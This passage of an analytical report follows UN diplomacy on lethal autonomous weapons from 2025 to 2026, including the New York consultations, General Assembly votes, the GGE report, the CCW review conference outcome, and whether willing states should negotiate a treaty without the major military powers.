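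Paragraph 6 is a better benchmark than the whole resolution, because about as many states voted on it and none voted against. It received 152 yes votes, 14 more than the treaty clause and 18 more than the New York venue. Those gaps are a fair estimate of how many governments accepted the general approach but would not endorse a treaty call or a meeting in New York. Some of these governments probably voted for the resolution as a whole, since more states abstained on those two provisions than on the full text, but the published totals do not identify them.

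Paragraph 9, which set up the New York talks and entitled civil society to participate fully, met slightly more resistance than the mention of a treaty, which committed states to nothing. The preambular paragraph on conferences held outside the CCW, including Austria's in Vienna, drew five votes against, more than any other part of the resolution.

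## The push for treaty negotiations at the New York consultations and after

### Two days in New York

The informal consultations took place at UN headquarters on 12 and 13 May 2025. Officials from 96 states attended, about half the UN's membership. At least two dozen of those states had not joined the CCW, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025).

The meeting opened with video messages from Guterres and Spoljaric, who repeated their call for a treaty by 2026. In den Bosch then briefed delegates on the work of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). According to UNODA's meeting page, a UN official introduced the Secretary-General's report, and Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of Stop Killer Robots, gave a second briefing under the same item. The other sessions covered legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions, and finally regional conferences on autonomous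 weapons.

Several governments raised subjects that had been neglected in Geneva. Algeria said autonomous weapons "fundamentally challenge the right to life". Austria, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Guatemala were among those worried about accountability. A court may be unable to hold an operator criminally liable for what an unpredictable machine does, and victims would struggle to win a civil case against its programmers. Many states from the Global South warned that armed groups would acquire the weapons and that wars would become easier to start, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need for all states*.

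The major military powers took little part in these discussions. The speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) shows the United States, China, India and Israel speaking only in the session on the GGE's work. Russia spoke there and in the legal session. Only about 40 states spoke on their own behalf over the two days. Reaching Critical Will's *Informal consultations on autonomous weapon systems demonstrate wide support* (2025) reports that most states strongly supported a binding instrument, but this can only refer to most of the states that spoke.

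### What the coalition asked of states

In April, Stop Killer Robots had circulated a policy brief, *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), asking states to attend the consultations, welcome the progress made in every forum, and express the urgency of concluding a binding treaty. States could do all of this even though the consultations had no power to make decisions.

The coalition said the GGE's work could provide a basis for negotiations and did not ask governments to abandon the Group. But it thought the consensus rule made the CCW parties unlikely ever to agree on a mandate to negotiate a protocol, and it still wanted a forum where no state could block progress.

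The treaty it proposed had the same two prohibitions as before, with rules for all other systems. The brief gave two main arguments for the more contested prohibition, on targeting people. The practical argument was that civilians, and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, may be present wherever such a weapon operates, and that fences and warning signs cannot fully remove the danger. The moral argument was that a machine cannot recognise a human being as human, so letting it decide to kill is an affront to dignity.

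Better technology could weaken the practical argument. The coalition itself said autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants "at least in the near term". The moral argument will not persuade a government that cares only whether the weapon hits a lawful target.

The coalition also argued in New York that the problem extends beyond war. On 12 May it held a side event with Austria's UN mission on a new report by Human Rights Watch and a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School. The report covers policing as well as armed conflict, and argues that autonomous weapons would infringe the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and remedy, and the principles of dignity and non-discrimination. For instance, police may lawfully kill only as a last resort, and the coalition doubts that a machine could judge when no other option remains. This is a good reason to discuss the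 subject outside the CCW, where the talks have focused on humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict.

Ten of the coalition's member organisations spoke during the two days, and the coalition spoke in three of the thematic sessions. It told delegates that more than 120 states had "publicly affirmed the need" for a treaty. Only 96 states attended, so that figure could not be confirmed at the meeting.

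### What it wanted next

Marit Seyer of the coalition's Austrian campaign presented its main demands in a statement during the session on regional conferences. Stop Killer Robots (2025) urged states to meet again in New York under the General Assembly and to prepare another resolution, "more ambitious in setting the goal of negotiating" a treaty in 2026.

The consultations could not grant either request because both needed a new vote in the Assembly, which would return to the subject that autumn. Some diplomats hoped the meeting would at least put pressure on military powers that feared losing battlefield advantages, according to KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*. Human Rights Watch wanted to move faster than the coalition and called on states to commit to opening negotiations in 2025. On the coalition's timetable, states would have had at most a year to finish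 a treaty by the deadline Guterres had set.

Other governments wanted the work on autonomous weapons to stay with the GGE in Geneva. Australia read a joint statement for 21 countries, including Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They described the New York meeting as a chance to inform other UN members about the GGE and invite them to join the CCW (Australian Mission to the United Nations, *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025). They said a process outside the Group "would take us backwards rather than forwards". They argued mainly that the GGE had the necessary military, technical and legal expertise and the best chance of producing an outcome all states could accept.

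Five of the 21 (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania) had abstained on Resolution 79/62. Their support for this statement suggests that they abstained at least partly because of the choice of forum.

Article 36 later wrote in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* that the statement was intended to stop states from discussing the issue outside Geneva. This is a campaign group's interpretation, but the text of the statement supports much of it. The 21 states did not object to the meeting they were attending, but they gave no reason to hold another.

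### Forty-two states and a third resolution

In September 2025, some of the same governments preferred Geneva but did not oppose negotiations. On the last day of that month's GGE session, Brazil led a statement in which 42 states said they were ready to "move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW". The negotiations would be based on the "rolling text", the chair's evolving draft of elements for an instrument, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025).

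Nine of the 21 countries in Australia's statement also joined this one, including France, Germany, Italy and Sweden, but Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom did not. Article 36 found the British position hard to defend. The United Kingdom had said that the GGE was the best place to make progress, but would not say that the Group was ready for the next step.

Stop Killer Robots called the statement a real step forward, although it offered less than the coalition wanted. The 42 states proposed to negotiate under the consensus rule, and the draft contained no ban on systems that target people. Article 36 thought this gap was unlikely to close soon. It also expected any negotiations in the CCW to start no earlier than 2027, and thought it close to likely that Russia, the United States or others would block them or insist on something weaker than a treaty.

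Almost three months later, the General Assembly turned down both of the coalition's requests from May. Resolution 80/57, adopted on 1 December 2025, has four operative paragraphs, down from twelve in its predecessor. In it, the Assembly encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" but did not schedule a meeting. It also called on the CCW parties to work towards completing the GGE's elements "with a view to future negotiations", without saying when these should start or whether their result should be binding.

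The new phrase about negotiations still went further than Resolution 79/62, whose operative paragraphs did not mention negotiations. But the preamble was weaker than the one adopted in 2024. The Assembly had then noted the Secretary-General's calls to "urgently conclude" treaty negotiations. It now noted calls to "commence" them, along with his remark that the work in Geneva was "moving in the right direction".

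The First Committee approved the text by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the Assembly adopted it by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. Compared with the vote on Resolution 79/62, abstentions fell from 15 to 7, perhaps because dropping the New York meeting reassured some cautious governments, but votes against rose from 3 to 6. The paragraph about future negotiations passed by 138 to 5, with 14 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will. It drew more votes against than any other paragraph voted on separately.

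Stop Killer Robots called the resolution "a modest approach" and regretted that it did not mandate more consultations. It said states at the CCW review conference due in November 2026 should commit to starting negotiations immediately "with all those who are willing to do so".

### The Geneva decisions of 2026

By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots was insisting that "nothing less than" a move to negotiating a binding instrument was acceptable that year. In its briefing to governments, the coalition said that the review conference should give negotiators a mandate for a legal instrument and that one year would be enough time. Resolution 80/57 had put autonomous weapons on the Assembly's agenda again for that autumn, but the coalition did not ask for a fourth resolution and asked states only to declare their support for negotiations in the First Committee.

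The coalition had also become more flexible about the forum. In April 2025 it had insisted on one where nobody could block progress, but it now said that the route mattered less than starting negotiations. Its first choice was a mandate adopted by consensus at the review conference. If that failed, it pointed to Article 8 of the CCW, under which any party can propose a new protocol in writing. The Secretary-General then asks the parties for their views, and if at least 65 of the 128 agree, he must convene a negotiating conference open to every state. The coalition did not explain how such a conference would adopt a text, so a majority could start negotiations this way but might not be able to finish them.

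The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September, completing its work. The report describes what a lethal autonomous weapons system is, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and others had insisted on cuts, according to Human Rights Watch. The final version no longer mentions ethics or the design and development of weapons. It also omits predictability and reliability, both part of the coalition's standard of meaningful human control.

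Governments could therefore agree on a text only by removing much of what the coalition wanted in a treaty. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reported that Van Rooijen accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. Human Rights Watch still considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations. By then 76 states supported negotiating, including 70 CCW parties. Article 8 required 65 parties, so the 70 were enough if all of them would also have backed a written proposal that Russia and the United States opposed.

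Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the review conference launch negotiations. The conference opened on Monday 16 November. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, according to the headline of its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

The conference ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be legally binding. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The United States and Israel had also opposed binding rules, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

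The result met none of the coalition's three conditions for a mandate: negotiations, on a legal instrument, within a year. Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could look half full or half empty. In an AFP report carried by Geo News, one diplomat who attended said that a protocol "remains a possibility", and with a short deadline. The work has moved slightly beyond the GGE's earlier task of formulating elements, but a state that opposes a treaty can keep opposing it until 2028 and then block it.

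### Should willing states go ahead without the rest?

Campaigners had proposed bypassing the CCW long before this outcome. After the previous review conference failed in December 2021, the coalition announced "new hope" that treaty negotiations would start in 2022, in a press release that UNA-UK republished. Amnesty International UK has also urged committed states to lead an outside process like those that banned antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions. In November 2026 Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on risks from AI, implored frustrated governments to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard" (Future of Life Institute, *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration*, 2026).

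The coalition argues that states which still value international law should make new rules even if others refuse, to protect civilians and the law. The GGE's final report adds to the case for this, because Russia and the United States obtained cuts to a text that they may never accept as binding. Governments negotiating without them could keep the provisions on ethics and reliability, and the two countries were unlikely to sign anyway.

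One objection to such a treaty is that it would not bind the countries most likely to build and use these weapons. Lex International, a Geneva group that funds work on the issue, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents of negotiations. States that did join would also be giving up weapons that a hostile neighbour outside the treaty could keep.

The history of the landmine treaty supports both sides. The treaty greatly reduced the use of landmines even though the United States, Russia, China and India never joined. But Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all decided in 2025 to leave it because they feared Russia.

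It is also an imperfect model. The coalition's own 2025 brief says that autonomous weapons are not a class of weapon like landmines, since any system can count as one if its user sets it to choose targets from sensor data. A landmine is easy to recognise, but an outsider looking at a drone strike may be unable to tell whether a person approved the target. That would make it harder to shame a government that stayed outside an autonomous weapons treaty, or to catch a member that broke it.

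It is also unclear which states are willing. The counts made since 2025 measure different things:

| Date | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42 | Negotiations within the CCW, based on the rolling text |
| August 2026 | 130 | A binding instrument |
| September 2026 | 76 | A move to negotiations |
| November 2026 | 98 | A binding instrument, midway through the review conference |

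The number of governments that would negotiate outside the CCW without the leading military powers is probably well below 76, though none of these figures measures it. The 42 states of September 2025 specified the CCW as the forum, and nine of them had said four months earlier that an outside process would be a step backwards. Willing states could also have started their own talks at any time since the failure of 2021, but they have not.

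The objection about absent powers is a convincing reason to doubt that a treaty among willing states would soon restrain Russia or the United States. It is a weaker reason to keep waiting, because twelve years of CCW talks have not produced binding rules for those countries either. Without a partial treaty, there will probably be no treaty until at least 2028.

A treaty's effect would therefore depend largely on whether countries such as France, Germany, Italy and Sweden joined. These countries have significant arms industries and have said they are ready to negotiate in Geneva. Their participation could change how some advanced weapons are designed and make it harder for their allies to ignore the rules. Without them, the treaty would mostly bind states that were not going to build these weapons anyway.
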